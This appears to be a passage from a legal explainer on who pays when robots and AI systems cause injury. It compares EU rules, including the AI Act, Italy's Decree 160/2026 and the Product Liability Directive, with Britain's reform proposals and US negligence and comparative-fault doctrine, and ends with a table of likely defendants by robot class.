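A breach of the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation can make it easier to claim compensation, though neither law is mainly for that purpose. If a robot fails to give its supervisor a required alert and someone is hurt as a result, the claimant can use the breach to have the robot presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive.

Italy has gone further with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. Courts presume that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage unless the defendant rebuts this, though the decree creates no new strict liability. Courts can also order disclosure of system logs and information on human oversight, and claimants can sue the liability insurer directly. Proving that a system complied with the AI Act does not by itself protect the defendant.

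The decree also makes it a crime for makers and professional users of a high-risk system to omit required human-oversight measures if the omission endangers life or safety. A hospital that deliberately left a high-risk robot unsupervised could therefore face prosecution. This part of the decree will probably have little effect until the AI Act's own oversight duties apply.

### Britain's proposals and the argument in Brussels

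Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the older EU directive. The Act imposes strict liability, so claimants don't have to prove fault, but proving a defect in complex technology can be almost as hard. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has identified opacity, autonomy and latency among the difficulties with AI, according to CMS's *Product liability reform*. Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports that the Commission had already described the regime as "failing" to balance preventing harm with supporting business.

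On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission published provisional proposals, which its *Product liability* page summarises. They would treat software and AI systems as products, clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, and let courts presume a defect in some cases. A "risk-sharing mechanism" would also apply where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

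Northern Ireland has to follow the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, so a robot sold in Belfast may come under different rules from the same model sold in Liverpool. As of September, Eversheds Sutherland had found no significant progress in Northern Ireland towards implementing it.

Parties in the European Parliament disagree about reviving the AI liability proposal that the Commission withdrew. In an October debate described in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green members called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pointed out that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, of the Swedish centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

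Neither argument quite addresses the gap for robots, which is harm caused by careless use of a robot that is not defective. The Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers liable for defective robots, as it does for other defective products. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not set general rules on compensation. If a care home sent a non-defective robot down a corridor the manual says to avoid, an injured resident would have to sue the home under national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions. The withdrawn proposal would have made some claims of this kind easier to prove, as Italy's decree now does.

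### Fault and shares in American courts

Someone injured by a robot in the United States will often sue for both negligence and product liability. In a negligence claim, control matters because it determines which precautions were available. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a higher sensor would add $400 to the cost of a delivery robot, and would prevent an injury costing $300,000 that has a 1 in 500 chance of happening over the robot's life. The expected loss is $600, so leaving out the sensor looks careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is only $300, and the injured patient might recover nothing for negligence. Juries seldom do this calculation explicitly,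 but lawyers often argue about the same three quantities.

An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work. If a remote helper runs over a patient's foot, the patient would normally sue the helper's employer and might also sue the helper.

Product liability covers manufacturing faults, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. It is strict in principle, meaning that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. But for an unsafe design, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Whether an alternative was reasonable depends partly on its cost, such as the price of an added sensor, so a claim about a robot's software can come close to a negligence claim.

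Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame in percentages, and claimants who share the blame usually lose part of their award. Many states bar the claim if the claimant's share reaches or passes half. In *Benavides*, the jury's division of blame left Tesla liable for only about a third of the compensation, apart from punitive damages.

The EU directive would produce a different result for the same victims. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability may be reduced if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. If a European court found a similar car defective, bystanders could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover some of it from the driver. This protects victims when the driver has no money. The American division follows each party's fault more closely, but in states where defendants pay only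 their own shares, victims may never collect the driver's share.

### Paying without fault when nobody steers

Legislators could go further than product liability and make whoever runs a robot pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless and the machine was not defective. Germany already does this for the keepers of motor vehicles. Under product liability, a claimant may get nothing if a well-tested robot dog learns an odd gait and breaks a child's wrist.

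The best argument for such a rule is that a bystander did not choose the risk and cannot find out what went wrong inside the machine, while the company has the data and receives the income. In the sensor example with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, the maker would save money by leaving out the $400 sensor under either rule, but under strict liability it would pay the expected $300 in harm instead of leaving the patient to bear it. The price of the robot would then include the cost of the injuries it causes, which gives the company a reason to consider whether to run so many. Courts could also compensate injured people without blaming the nearest operator.

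One objection to strict liability is that it could penalise a safer machine. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers injure 100 people, 60 of them through carelessness, and driverless cars injure 70. If human drivers pay only for the injuries they cause carelessly, but the driverless company pays for every injury its cars cause, the company pays for 70 injuries and the drivers for 60, although the driverless cars hurt fewer people. Higher fares might then keep passengers in the more dangerous human-driven cars. Germany largely avoids this problem because its strict liability also covers cars that people drive.

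Critics also worry that a company that must pay either way will have less reason to investigate. This seems less serious, because preventing the next accident saves money and the company can often recover part of the cost from whoever was at fault. But a small care home might struggle to afford strict liability, so the rule would work best with compulsory insurance, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

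The case for strict liability seems strongest for bystanders. It seems weaker for someone injured by an assistive arm they were helping to steer, because that person chose to use the machine and may have caused the movement. But if they cannot tell which part of the movement they caused, they still need access to the logs and some help proving their claim.

### Where a claim would start

The table shows a sensible first target for a claim in each class, assuming that the injured person is a worker in the case of industrial arms, the wearer for implants, the user for shared-autonomy systems, and a patient or bystander for teleoperated machines and self-driving vehicles. National law can change the order.

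| Class | Whom to pursue first | Ground | Evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed industrial arm | The employer's insurer for workers' compensation; then the integrator | Injury at work; then defective design of the cell or its program | The risk assessment, the program as it ran, door and stop records | The worker bypassed a guard, or the employer altered the cell |
| Teleoperated robot | The operator's employer; for a road vehicle in Germany, the keeper | Negligence; strict liability for the keeper | Commands, delay, the picture on the screen, training records | The operator took proper care, and the link or machine failed |
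| Shared-autonomy system | The maker | Defective design or inadequate warnings | Both commands, the inferred goal, how the system combined them | The user's own command caused the harm |
| Implanted device | The clinician or hospital over the settings; the maker over the design | Negligence; product liability | Past settings, the device's memory, software versions | The settings followed normal practice; in the US, federal approval may bar the claim |
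| Self-driving vehicle | In Britain, usually the insurer; in Germany, the keeper or its insurer; in the US, the company running or making the car | Statutory or strict liability; in the US, negligence or product liability | Mode changes, sensor data, remote sessions | Someone else caused the crash, or the car was not defective |

If the car was using a level 2 system, the claimant would normally claim against the driver first, and also against the manufacturer if its design or advertising made inattention more likely.

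The first party a claimant pursues may not be the one who had the most control. An injured factory worker starts with workers' compensation, even though the integrator may have made the key decision. Claimants also need to act before the evidence disappears. The directive allows three years to start a claim, but the Percept brain stimulator's long-term record goes back at most 60 days. If a wearer waits until they have chosen a defendant, the record may no longer cover the day in question.
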